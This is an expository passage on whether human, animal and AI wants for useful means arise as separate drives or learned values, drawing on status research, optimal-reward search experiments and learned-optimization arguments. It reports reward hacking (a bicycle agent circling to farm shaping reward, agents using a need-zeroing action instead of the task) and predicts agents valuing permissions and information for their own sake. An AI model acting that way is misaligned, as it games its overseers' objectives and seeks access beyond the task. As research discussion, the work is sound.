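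In 2011 Lotte Thomsen and colleagues showed infants cartoons of a large block and a small block that got in each other's way. Infants of about 10 months or older looked longer when the large block gave way, as if they had expected the small one to yield. This suggests that children understand something about dominance before they can have gained much from rank. However, an infant could have that understanding without wanting to be dominant.

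Animal experiments come closer to motivation. In many species, an animal that has just won a contest is more likely to win the next one, which biologists call the winner effect. In 2017 Hailan Hu's laboratory stimulated cells in the prefrontal cortex of mice, and the mice began pushing higher-ranking rivals backwards out of a narrow tube. After enough of these wins, some mice kept their higher rank without stimulation. The brain evidently has machinery for competing, and winning changes it, but that would also be true if the animal had learned to expect something good from winning. Other researchers have found that male mice will learn to poke their noses into a port to get access to a weaker male they can attack. This meets Teitelbaum's criterion, because the mice learn an arbitrary action, but they may be working for the fight rather than the rank.

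### The case for a learned means

A child born with no interest in status would soon have reasons to develop one. Popular children get to choose the game, and adults listen to confident speakers. Each such experience could raise the learned value of being looked up to, and there would be no reason for that value to fade, because status keeps bringing these benefits.

A broader version of this idea traces the desire for status to a desire for control over one's future. Some AI researchers call such control empowerment and measure it by how much an agent's actions can affect what happens to it. In a simple world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can bring about. If a low-ranking monkey can reach 2 feeding places without a fight and a high-ranking one can reach 8, the first has an empowerment of 1 bit and the second has 3 bits.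 A monkey that wanted more options would then try to rise in rank, even if it had no specific drive for rank.

The explanations make different predictions, but mostly about situations that seldom occur:

| Situation | Separate drive for status | Learned from other rewards | General wish for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank brings no benefits for years, and the person knows it | Keeps seeking rank | Gradually stops | Stops |
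| An honorary title with no powers | Attractive | Attractive if titles have usually paid | Unattractive |
| Secret control over events, with no credit | Leaves the want unsatisfied | Depends on what the control brings | Satisfying |

There is a little evidence about the last two rows. Anderson and colleagues mention findings that respect from other people strongly predicts happiness, while money and power do not. If people wanted respect only for the control it gives them, power should make them at least as happy. But some of the studies behind those findings combined status with money and power in one measure, so they can't separate the effects.

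Obscure hobbies are an imperfect test of the first row. People spend years earning a reputation on internet forums or in video games that brings them little elsewhere, but these hobbies also bring friends and entertainment, and a want for status learned at school might carry over to any group that resembles a school. In a better experiment, researchers could raise animals so that food, mates and safety never depended on rank, and then see whether the animals would still press a lever for a chance to win a contest.

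### How an inborn reaction could attach to a learned idea

A want for status would be harder for genes to build in than a want for sugar, because sugar always tastes sweet but no sight, sound or smell always indicates status. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people in the United States sought status by emphasising their competence, while Latin Americans emphasised generosity. In another society people might gain status through hunting, and in a design firm through creativity. Genes cannot contain a list of these markers, and a newborn brain has no concept of status that a want could be tied to.

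Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety at the Astera Institute, proposes a detailed solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He divides the brain roughly into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, learns about the world from scratch. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits for things like pain and hunger. These circuits cannot interpret what the cortex has learned, so something has to connect the two parts.

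Byrnes starts with fear of spiders. The brainstem has a crude detector for small skittering shapes, which sets off a jolt of alarm. It also turns the person's eyes and attention to the spider, so that the cortex is thinking about it. A mechanism he calls a short-term predictor learns which thoughts in the cortex tend to come with alarm, and can later set off the alarm on its own. That is why a person feels uneasy on hearing that there is a spider behind them, even though nothing has triggered the detector.

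He thinks that social wants develop in a similar way. Inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and eye contact. When one of them fires, the brain briefly ignores its own body's feelings, and the cortex's representation of feelings reflects the other person instead. If that person seems pleased, an inborn circuit turns this into reward. Roughly, on Byrnes's account,

reward = importance of the person × friendliness towards them × their apparent pleasure

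People feel negative friendliness toward an enemy, so they find the enemy's pleasure unpleasant. A boss's smile affects them more than a neighbour's, even if they like both equally, because the boss is more important to them.

So far this explains compassion and spite. Byrnes uses eye contact to extend the explanation to status. When an acquaintance, whom he calls Zoe, looks someone in the eye, she is usually thinking about that person at that moment. The circuit therefore responds most strongly when Zoe's feelings are about the person she is looking at. Over many such moments, that person learns to want Zoe to feel good about them in particular, not only to feel good in general. This want to feel liked or admired leads people to seek prestige. Byrnes suggests a separate drive to feel feared, which would lead them to seek dominance. In *Social status part 2/2*, he presents these two drives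 as an alternative to an inborn drive to lead.

In the terms used for the squirrel, feeling admired would be a primary reward, while a job title or a fashionable coat would have only learned value. The coat should lose its appeal once nobody admires it, but the want for admiration should remain. Jays show the same division between a drive and the learned value of its objects when they stop hiding the worms that thieves take but keep hiding peanuts.

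Byrnes is confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, but he calls the specific social circuits speculative and doesn't know where in the brain some of their main parts are. If a single circuit produces both compassion and a craving for admiration, people with a lot of one should also have a lot of the other, but Byrnes doubts that they do. He answers that it depends on what triggers the circuit during a person's life. Someone who reacts only to direct eye contact will come to crave admiration, while someone who reacts to any passing stranger will become more compassionate. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute until someone measures those reactions separately from the traits.

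### Has the want for status survived modern life?

Eli Tyre draws a larger conclusion from status in the online essay *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. Writers on AI safety often use human evolution as a warning about alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goal its designers intend. Selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them a desire for sex, which they could satisfy without having children once they had contraception.

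Tyre thinks status is a different case. People seek it through whatever their culture admires, such as scientific citations, money or military success. They also plan for it over decades, in careers that did not exist when the want evolved. So selection seems to have connected human planning to an abstract idea that each person has to learn.

After much criticism, Tyre called the essay badly written and restated its point more narrowly. Some people had argued that selection could never have made humans want descendants as such, because it can only make them want things they can perceive fairly directly. Male sexual desire fits that claim, since a man may be attracted to a woman's skin and figure even after learning that she is infertile. But Tyre cannot think of a similar list of features for status, which people want even on forums where nobody sees anyone's face. If selection could make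 people pursue status, the general argument that it cannot make them want abstract things is wrong. Tyre adds that this does not show that alignment is easy.

Byrnes doubts that people have a single concept of status for an inborn want to attach to. He imagines Bob, who wants to sit at the cool kids' table at lunch and dreams of being a movie star at dinner. An observer could call both status seeking, but Bob may never have connected them, and an inborn reaction could make each appealing separately. Tyre answers that people steer towards prestige so consistently, in such different forms, that a shared concept seems likely. Neither has direct evidence about what is in the head of someone like Bob, but under Byrnes's account the genes have to specify less. His account also fits a finding in *Be careful what you wish for* that people give less status to those who seem to want it, so Bob might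 gain more status if he honestly thought that he just loved acting.

Another objection, which Tyre also raises in the essay, is that Tyre may be defining status to fit whatever people turned out to seek. If they had ended up seeking something slightly different, we would now call that "status" instead. One commenter points out that grooming marks status in some primates, yet learning this doesn't make anyone want to be groomed. Others complain that the idea can explain any choice afterwards, whether a man works late (for promotion) or goes out with his friends (for standing among them). A defender replies that the idea still rules out a great deal, since most things a person could do on a given evening would not raise their status. This is a fair reply, but it supports only a loose tendency to seek status. As another commenter says, nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether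 people aim at exactly that.

People clearly still pursue status, but its link with having descendants is weaker than it was. Von Rueden and Jaeggi report that in modern industrial societies, richer men have only modestly more children, largely because more of the poorer men have none. Where children's prospects depend heavily on inherited wealth, investing in status can even lead parents to have fewer children. A person who delays having children for a career is much like a person who uses contraception. Both still have the original want, for status in one case and sex in the other, but acting on it no longer leads to children as it used to.

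Either a separate drive or a learned want could explain this persistence. Status has lost some of its value for reproduction but very little of its value for getting income, partners and influence, which are the rewards an individual learns from. Byrnes mentions that people might one day become addicted to digital friends that flatter them, and this could help tell the two explanations apart. Such a program has no status to share and no favours to give. If people kept seeking its praise for years, knowing that it praises everybody, it would be hard to explain their behaviour by what the praise had brought them.

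## Computer searches for the best reward: boxes, worms and limited planning

Researchers can know exactly what a simulated animal's primary rewards are and rerun its life with different ones, neither of which is possible with a person. They can test many reward functions, each over a whole lifetime, and see which brings the highest fitness. If the best function rewards something besides fitness, a separate drive for that thing was useful to that animal.

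### One search inside another

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a problem that a computer can solve, and Singh and colleagues extended it in 2010. The problem starts with an agent that learns during its life. It also needs a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments that the agent might be born into, and a fitness function F, which gives a score to h, the full history of one life. The optimal reward function, r*, is the candidate under which the agent achieves the highest fitness on average:

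r* = arg max over r of the average of F(h)

"Arg max over r" means the r that makes the quantity largest. The average covers both the choice of environment and the luck within each life. The agent has no access to F and only tries to collect the reward that r gives it.

Finding r* takes two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, which represents learning, the agent spends one lifetime looking for a good policy by trial and error. The outer search, which represents natural selection, compares reward functions. For each candidate, the researchers sample an environment, start the agent with no experience, run its life and record its fitness. They repeat this in many environments and average the results.

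Singh and colleagues expected that a reward function should reflect what all the environments have in common, because it has to serve in every one of them. The agent can learn the rest, such as where the food is in its current environment. Rayo and Robson make roughly the same division between facts that stay the same for generations and facts that an individual can observe.

The candidates always include rewards for fitness alone, so the best candidate can't do worse than those. The experiments can show whether another candidate does better, and what it rewards.

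### Thirst and boxes

In the first experiment, an agent moved around a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness directly, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 on each step.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so relieving thirst while hungry raised its reward by 0.04. Every function that beat the best food-only reward also punished thirst. The size of the punishment mattered a great deal, because agents punished too heavily for thirst kept drinking when they should have been eating. A food-only agent could eventually have learned to value water, as Hull's theory would predict, but a built-in penalty for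 thirst helped agents within a life of 75,000 steps.

Water is necessary for eating in that world, so a want for it is not very surprising. The next experiment is closer to play. Two boxes stood in different corners of the grid. To eat, the agent had to find a closed box, open it and eat on the next step, while the box was half-open. After that, the prey escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Fitness was the number of meals.

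In one condition, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food at all for the first 10,000. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed. These are the best function in that condition and the best that rewarded only eating:

| Agent's situation | Best reward | Best food-only reward |
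|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open only immediately after the agent opens it. Under the best reward, opening a box therefore gives a hungry agent 0.04 more reward than anything else it can do without food. The agent spends the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and so learns where they are and how to reach them. When food appears, the agent starts eating at close to its full rate. The food-only agent gets −0.01 on every step of the first half, whatever it does, and has to learn what boxes are for after food appears.

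The best reward also favoured opening boxes when there was food from the start. Agents with that reward ran back and forth between the two boxes, while agents rewarded only for food mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Singh and colleagues had chosen a closing rate that made running the better strategy. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but often didn't stop to eat.

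These agents pass the test of early appearance, since they open boxes before any box has contained food. They also keep opening them for thousands of steps without eating. The experiment never removed the food permanently, but the reward function is fixed for life, so opening boxes would still have given the same reward of 0.04.

### The bird that kept looking in the same place

In the second experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent is a bird in a 3 by 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors, joined at their open ends. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the far end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when the two are on the same square.

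This bird is a planner. It counts what has followed each action in each situation, uses the counts as a model of the world, and calculates the best course of action under that model without any limit on how far ahead it looks. Its reward has two parts:

reward = a × (1 if it has just eaten) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action that it took on the previous step earns nothing from the second part. One that it last took two steps ago earns half of b, and one from 20 steps ago earns 95 percent of b. The search chose the weights a and b. Each life lasted 10,000 steps, and the results are averages over 200 environments:

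| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |

The best reward puts much more weight on doing something the bird hasn't done lately than on eating. The bird goes through the corridors one after another and eats what it finds.

The bird that wants only worms typically finds one and then almost no more, because it has no memory of where it has recently looked. Its model treats what it can currently observe as the complete state of the world. If it has entered the end of the top corridor five times and found a worm once, it puts the chance of a worm on its next visit at one in five. The true chance is zero, because a new worm never appears where the bird ate the last one. Each failure lowers the estimate, to one in six and then one in seven, but never to zero. The model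 also assumes that an action the bird has never tried will change nothing, so the bird sees no value in exploring new corridors and keeps going back to the same place.

The gap between 408.7 and 1.1 is easy to overinterpret, because a bird that moves at random eats over 50 times as many worms as the food-only planner. Almost any disturbance would have helped that planner. The agents in the boxes experiment took occasional random actions, but the worm planner acts randomly only to break ties. Singh and colleagues did not report results for a food-only planner with occasional random actions, which would have been a better baseline. Random movement is a more informative comparison, and a bird with the best reward still eats nearly seven times as many worms as one that moves at random.

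Singh and colleagues asked what reward suits this particular agent, and the weak baseline is legitimate for that question. But natural selection can change the agent as well as its rewards, so a lineage of such birds might have evolved a better memory instead.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested a bird with that memory. It remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal, and its plans took into account what it would learn by looking. Its only reward was for eating worms, and it ate 0.115 of them per step, compared with 0.075 for the forgetful bird with the best added reward. The added reward made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory. These figures are averages over 200,000 steps, so they can't be compared directly with the totals for a 10,000-step life.

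### How far ahead the bird can plan

The forgetful bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but its model of the world was wrong. To study limited planning separately, Sorg and colleagues let the bird always see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best weights on eating and on actions the bird had not taken recently.

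Looking eight steps ahead is enough for the bird to plan a route to any worm in this grid. In the worst case, it needs two moves to leave one corridor, two to reach another and two to get to the end of it. Eating takes a seventh step, and the reward arrives on the eighth. If the bird can look only three steps ahead and the worm is six away, all its moves look equally good and it picks one at random. If it also gets a reward for actions it hasn't taken recently, it searches the grid systematically and soon gets close enough to plan a route to the worm.

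The added reward helped most at intermediate planning depths, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning. At depth 0 it made no difference, because a bird that doesn't plan moves randomly whatever its rewards are. At depth 8 it no longer helped, because a bird that wanted only worms already planned perfectly. The depth-8 bird corresponds to Samuelson and Swinkels's animal that understands its world completely and does best by wanting only descendants.

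Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other kinds of limit: an added reward should help less as an agent gets closer to having no limits. But the planning depth at which the gain disappears depends on the task. Looking eight steps ahead counts as perfect foresight here only because no worm is ever more than eight steps away. A squirrel with a nut in October would have to look months ahead, so even a clever squirrel might be in the middle of the range of planning depths.

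### Other limits call for other wants

An agent may also have a model that is accurate in most places and badly wrong in one. In another of Sorg and colleagues' worlds, a dark room lies across the short route to the worm. The room has two squares that the bird can't tell apart, and the bird's model can't represent this. A bird that wants only worms keeps going in and out on the same side, because it expects to sometimes come out on the other.

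Here the researchers let the search also use the recent error in the bird's predictions and the novelty of an action. The best reward punished prediction errors heavily, with a weight of −0.963, and rewarded eating and novelty. The bird learned to go the long way round. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) compares this sort of punishment to anxiety. A want like this could outlast its usefulness, because if someone lit the dark room, a bird that had learned to avoid it would be slow to find out.

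In a third world, a fan replaced the dark room and blew the bird away from the worm. The table gives worms eaten per step in each world. The ideal agent in the first column is the bird that remembers where it has looked, and in the other two it is the best possible bird that avoids the troublesome squares.

| | Hidden worm | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
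| Reward for eating only | 0.00001 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Ideal agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

With the dark room and the fan, the food-only bird does better than random movement, so the objection to the baseline in the hidden-worm world is weaker here. The gains from an added reward are smaller, about sixfold and just over twofold, but more believable. The reward that the search found for the dark room also worked well with the fan, where the bird got 0.0782 worms per step. An aversion to places where one's predictions fail may therefore be useful in more than one world.

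A short life also limits an agent, even one that would learn the best policy given enough time. Sorg gave an agent a choice between worms and fish. Each fish added 1 to its fitness, 25 times as much as a worm. Eating worms was easy to learn, because the agent only had to stand in one corner and eat. To get a fish, it had to pick up a worm, carry it to another corner without eating it, and eat the fish there, which took about 12,000 steps to learn.

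Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Up to 25,000 steps, the best reward made the agent live on worms, and from 26,000 it made the agent fish. For lifetimes of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it made worms very rewarding and fish very unpleasant, even though fish were worth more. This was best because an agent that started fishing would not have lived long enough to make up for the time spent learning. For longer lifetimes, the best reward punished eating worms, so that the agent wouldn't eat its bait.

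Agents rewarded only for fitness also switched to fish, but not until their lives lasted about 40,000 steps. Both kinds of agent could learn and neither had a faulty picture of the world, so the difference came from how quickly each learned a good policy from its rewards.

### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

Engineers often add rewards to speed up learning, but they worry that the added rewards will change what the program ends up doing. Sorg describes a well-known case in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small reward for riding towards the goal. At first they didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward on each lap.

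In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which added rewards are safe in this respect. Their method, potential-based shaping, pays the agent for changes in a score, like the exploration bonuses that Lidayan and colleagues proved safe. Here the score, called the potential and written Φ, depends only on the situation:

added reward = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

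The number γ, slightly below 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts a reward for each step it has to wait. For the bicycle, Φ could be closeness to the goal. Leaving the discount aside, riding a metre closer earns 1 and riding a metre away costs 1, so a full circle earns nothing. As with Lidayan and colleagues' bonuses, the scores between the first situation and the last cancel, so the discounted total over H steps is

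total added reward = γ^H × Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

Over a long life the first term shrinks towards zero, and the second is the same whatever the agent does, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. For tasks that end, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends this guarantee to more complicated bonuses, including ones that depend on the agent's history.

This guarantee makes such rewards unsuitable as separate drives. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a large class of learning agents, adding a shaping reward is equivalent to giving the agent different starting values. Singh and colleagues point out that continued learning gradually erases these values. A shaping reward for opening boxes would act like the squirrel's estimate of 8 after the thieves arrived. A primary reward for opening boxes would remain through 10,000 steps without food, but the effect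 of a shaping reward might not, and then the agent would have stopped opening boxes by the time they were useful.

Shaping would not have helped the forgetful bird either. The bird already follows the best policy according to its own model, which is to go back to where it once found a worm. An added reward that doesn't change the best policy would leave the bird doing the same thing. A reward would help only if it made the bird prefer something that, according to its model, is a worse way to get worms.

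An exception arises when the agent's only limit is how far ahead it plans. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis prove that a shaping reward is equivalent to scoring the situation at the end of each plan, as Deep Blue scored chess positions. If those scores are exactly right, an agent that looks one step ahead chooses as well as one that looks to the end. So shaping alone could, in principle, have made the short-sighted bird that could see the worm choose as well as a bird that planned to the end. But somebody would first have to work out the right scores, which amounts to solving the problem for the bird.

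Shaping is less helpful when the planner makes mistakes. Sorg and colleagues put agents in small mazes with pits, where one move in five went wrong. For every action it considered, the agent imagined only two possible outcomes, so it often overestimated or underestimated how well a plan would turn out. Rewards that were free to take any form brought these agents close to the best possible performance at every planning depth tested, while shaping rewards did clearly worse. The errors arose throughout the plan, and shaping could not correct them by adding a score for the plan's last situation.

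### Who chose the candidates?

All these searches could find only rewards that the researchers had made available. Singh and colleagues let rewards depend on the state of the boxes so that the search could discover a reward for playing with them. They say they chose the reward for actions not taken recently because they expected systematic exploration to help. The experiments therefore show that selection would favour such wants if they were available, but not how a brain that could sense "half-open box" or "not done lately" would come to have a reward tied to it. The researchers also didn't simulate gradual evolution. For the boxes, they tried all 54,000 candidate rewards.

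Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed both restrictions somewhat. He evolved rewards for the world with food and water using genetic programming, which breeds small computer programs by varying and recombining the most successful ones. With the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, the evolved reward did better than the best of the 3,240. When Niekum added inputs that were random numbers, the evolved rewards soon stopped using them. Evolution can evidently select the useful inputs from a mixed set, although Niekum still had to supply those inputs.

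More recent work searches over much richer candidate rewards. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) evolves programs that score how interesting a new mathematical object is. An agent seeks out interesting objects, and the search keeps the programs that lead to the most outside reward in the long run, so it has the same two levels as the boxes experiment. In *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), language models write the reward programs, and there is no set task. A reward survives if the agent trained on it beats both random behaviour and every other agent in the population at collecting it. The resulting collection of skills later helped with new card-game tasks, but a reward can survive the selection process without being a means to anything, so the experiment gives little evidence about why selection would favour wanting something that is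 a means to an end.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) is the most direct recent test of what a reward found by search does outside the conditions of the search. Metoyer's agents moved through small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. The candidate rewards treated four events as ways of relieving a need: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing something. For each event, the search set how much the need mattered, how far the event relieved it and how fast it grew back. The project took about 1,900 training runs.

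The reward that Metoyer selected worked better on a task not used in the search than either a reward for the task alone or an ordinary novelty bonus. Still, only 4 of 20 agents solved that task reliably. All 20 solved it with a reward that Metoyer wrote by hand, specifically for picking up keys and opening the locked door. The choice of candidate events can evidently matter more than the search among them.

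Metoyer then added an action that set all the needs to zero. It gave the agent as much reward as satisfying every need would have, but did nothing for the task. On one task, agents with the selected reward had averaged an 83 percent success rate over the course of training. With the new action available, that fell to 14 percent, lower than for agents rewarded only for the task. In an earlier study with a hand-designed reward of the same kind, agents had learned to use such an action and stopped solving the task, even though solving it would have earned them more reward in total. The search didn't prevent this because the action didn't exist while it was running, so no candidate reward had lost fitness for being exploitable in this way.

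## Whether the evolutionary explanation carries over to gradient training

The simulated agents opened empty boxes because an outer search had tried thousands of reward functions over whole lifetimes and kept the best. Companies that train AI systems don't normally run such a search. They choose a reward function, or have a program learn one from people's judgements, and then use gradient-based training to make one network score well on it. If such a network ends up with a separate drive for something useful, there must be another explanation.

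### The argument from saved computation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers trained networks that plan towards a goal of their own. A network whose only goal was a high score would have to work out, each time, which things lead to one. The paper compares it to a child who cares only about spreading its genes, and who would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Through what the paper calls pre-computation, training can spare the network this work by giving it more immediate goals.

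Applied to useful means, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some means are useful in most training tasks.
2. Working out each time whether a means is useful costs computation.
3. Training favours cheaper routes to the same score.
4. So the network comes to value those means directly.

Suppose a company trains an agent to write software. Saving a backup before each change helps with most tasks, because changes often break things. Reading the existing files first and having permission to edit them also usually help. If the argument is right, the agent will come to want backups, information and permissions for their own sake. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* makes a similar prediction about AI systems trained for programming and office work. They would have a rough drive to complete the work, along with many vague reflexes and subgoals that also push toward completing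 it.

### How well the premises hold up

Some means are clearly useful in most tasks, but the exceptions matter. Suppose backups are useless in a share u of the training tasks, and that making one there wastes w points. Working out whether a backup is needed costs c points per task, counting both effort and mistakes. An agent that always makes backups then scores higher than one that works it out if

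u × w < c

If w is 10 and c is 0.5, always making backups is better than checking as long as backups are useless in fewer than 5 percent of tasks. Above 5 percent, training should favour checking. If the exceptions are easy to recognise, training may also teach the agent a simple rule for them, such as skipping the backup in folders that keep old versions.

How much computation the checking takes depends on the kind of network. A language model produces each piece of text in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so a long calculation may not fit into one pass. But a model that writes out its reasoning can read its earlier steps and continue from them. Hubinger and colleagues noted more generally that a network that can store and recall intermediate results has more time to compute. For a model that reasons in writing, checking whether a backup is needed might take only a sentence.

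A fixed goal can also save effort because, as Gershman (2025) points out in *Subjective functions*, an agent that has settled on a goal can search for a good policy among far fewer possibilities. Sticking with a goal may therefore help when computation or reward is scarce, even if the agent sometimes sticks with a bad one. This is a good reason for an agent to keep pursuing a means throughout a task, but a weaker reason for it to want that means in every task.

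The third premise is the weakest. An animal that spends longer thinking may miss a meal, but a network of this kind does the same amount of computation in every pass, however hard the problem is. Training doesn't directly reward it for doing less. There may be indirect pressure to do less, because the parts of a network used to work out whether backups help can't also be used to look for bugs. A company could add direct pressure by penalizing the agent for long written reasoning.

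Training also tends to find simple solutions, but these may be slow. A general planner can be short to describe but take a long time to run, while a long list of ready-made rules runs quickly. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that pressure for speed makes a network less likely to plan, but more likely to pursue proxies if it does plan.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the network could store a belief instead of a want. The belief "backups usually help" is as quick to use as the want "backups are good", and both lead to the same behaviour as long as backups help. If there is good evidence that backups don't help, an agent with only the belief should stop making them. The argument therefore needs a reason why training would produce the want rather than the belief.

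Hubinger and colleagues suggest that networks may become good at pursuing proxies first and adopt the intended goal later, if at all. Gradient-based training makes small changes, each of which has to improve the score given what the network can already do. Learning how to get a proxy can improve the score immediately, but learning how the proxy leads to the intended goal helps only once the network can already get the proxy. They call this argument informal, and it depends on the network's calculations dividing neatly into parts for these two skills.

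### What a genome can hold and what weights can hold

The economists who explained animal wants assumed that selection can produce a liking for carrots more easily than knowledge of vitamin A. A genome is small, so although it builds senses, reward circuits and a brain that learns, most detailed knowledge has to come from experience. Gradient-based training changes the network's weights directly, and weights can store facts as well as preferences. Companies usually train a language model to predict huge amounts of text before they reward it for completing tasks, so its weights already store facts such as what backups are for when the rewards begin.

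This is closer to the runs of Korb and Brumley's simulation in which knowledge evolved from the start and the agents ended up with weaker likings. If wants compensate for missing knowledge, a well-informed network should need fewer of them. The case for AI drives then depends more on limited computation, whereas missing information was enough to explain drives in animals.

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for pursuing it, whereas AI systems do encounter human values in their training. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* likewise argues that early training on human writing gives AI systems concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, which are then more likely to shape their motives. But it acknowledges that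 a system can understand such a concept without being motivated by it.

The size of the genome may also limit how many separate drives an animal can have. Hubinger and colleagues call DNA an information funnel because everything selection builds into a brain must be encoded in it. Gradient-based training has no such funnel. A large network has room for thousands of narrow habits, so anything resembling a drive in it might be much more specific than an animal's urge to store food.

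Training also gets far more feedback than evolution does. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one step. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies. AI developers don't run billions of learning steps, delete the result and slightly adjust the training setup before starting again. Pope mentions a milder two-level method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner level than in its outer one, and later work that got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner computation.

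Robson thought animals needed a liking for food because births are too rare to learn from. A training program can score millions of attempts, so it can often connect actions directly with the final score. This advantage is smaller for long tasks, because an agent that works for a day and receives a single score has much the same problem as a parent trying to learn from one birth.

Keeping a body alive gives animals another reason to have several drives. A network trained on a single score has no such body. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that temperature, water and other bodily conditions each have limits beyond which the animal dies. An animal has to stay within all of these limits, and eating more can't make up for a lack of water. Hamidi and Deacon also cite experiments in which agents with several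 competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with one reward. But researchers had designed those selves, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training would produce them.

Some writers doubt that human evolution is a warning about AI. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* says that evolution succeeded by its own measure, because human intelligence greatly increased our numbers and did not drive us extinct. That is a fair point about the result, but people can have many descendants without wanting them above all else. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that if the analogy with evolution holds, AI systems should be more likely to do just what training selected them for. But in the software example, training selects for making backups as well as for finished programs, so we can't infer from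 this argument which of the two the agent will want.

### How a learned preference can outlast its use

Many AI systems stop learning from reward before people start using them. A learned preference then has no way to fade, and it can act like a separate drive.

Suppose the software agent gets a reward only when its program passes the final tests. For the agent to learn to make backups, credit for that reward has to reach a much earlier step. Many training programs do this by learning a value for each situation and correcting it with an error that Gershman writes in essentially this form:

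error = reward + γ × value of next situation − value of present situation

As before, γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards. At first, only the situation just before the tests gains value. Reaching that situation then produces a positive error, though it brings no reward itself, so the situation before it gains value too. Over many tasks, having a backup becomes valuable in the same way.

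The program also makes an action more likely when it leads to better results than expected. Let p be the probability that the agent makes a backup, and let D be how much better the result is, on average, with a backup than without one. In a simple form of policy training, each round changes the agent's preference for backups, on average, by

change in preference = step size × p × (1 − p) × D

A preference of 0 makes p 50 percent, and a higher preference moves p towards 100 percent.

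With a step size of 4 and D equal to 1, five rounds of training raise p from 50 to 95 percent. Now suppose the company moves the agent to a system that saves every version automatically. Backups only waste time there, so D becomes −1. What happens next depends on whether training continues:

| Rounds since backups became useless | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a backup if training continues | 95% | 92% | 77% | 40% | 8% |
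| Chance of a backup if the weights are frozen | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The preference falls slowly at first because the agent rarely skips a backup, so training has few examples showing that skipping is better. If the weights are frozen, the preference doesn't fall at all, because training no longer compares the results with the old estimates and the weights still make a backup the likely choice.

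The agent could still stop making backups if its network responds to information in its input, such as a note that the system saves every version. It might have learned to do this from training tasks where backups were sometimes useless, or it might apply a general skill in reading instructions. If it reads and understands the note but still makes backups, its preference works much like a drive.

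In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares an evolved trait, such as the taste for sugar, to a cross-head screwdriver, which doesn't change shape when used on a different kind of screw. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope objects to using differences between ancestral and modern behaviour as a guide to AI. He argues that because people keep learning throughout life, ancestral and modern humans are separate "training runs", so a modern person is not equivalent to a trained hunter-gatherer moved into a city.

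Pope is right about what people learn, such as which foods to buy, but Yudkowsky's example is the inborn response to sugar, which one person's experience doesn't remove. Once a network's weights are frozen, its learned preferences are as fixed as that response. Further training can distinguish such a preference from a drive that the reward function supports. If the company resumed training on the new system, the preference for backups would fade unless the reward function rewarded backups directly.

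### When the reward function pays for the means

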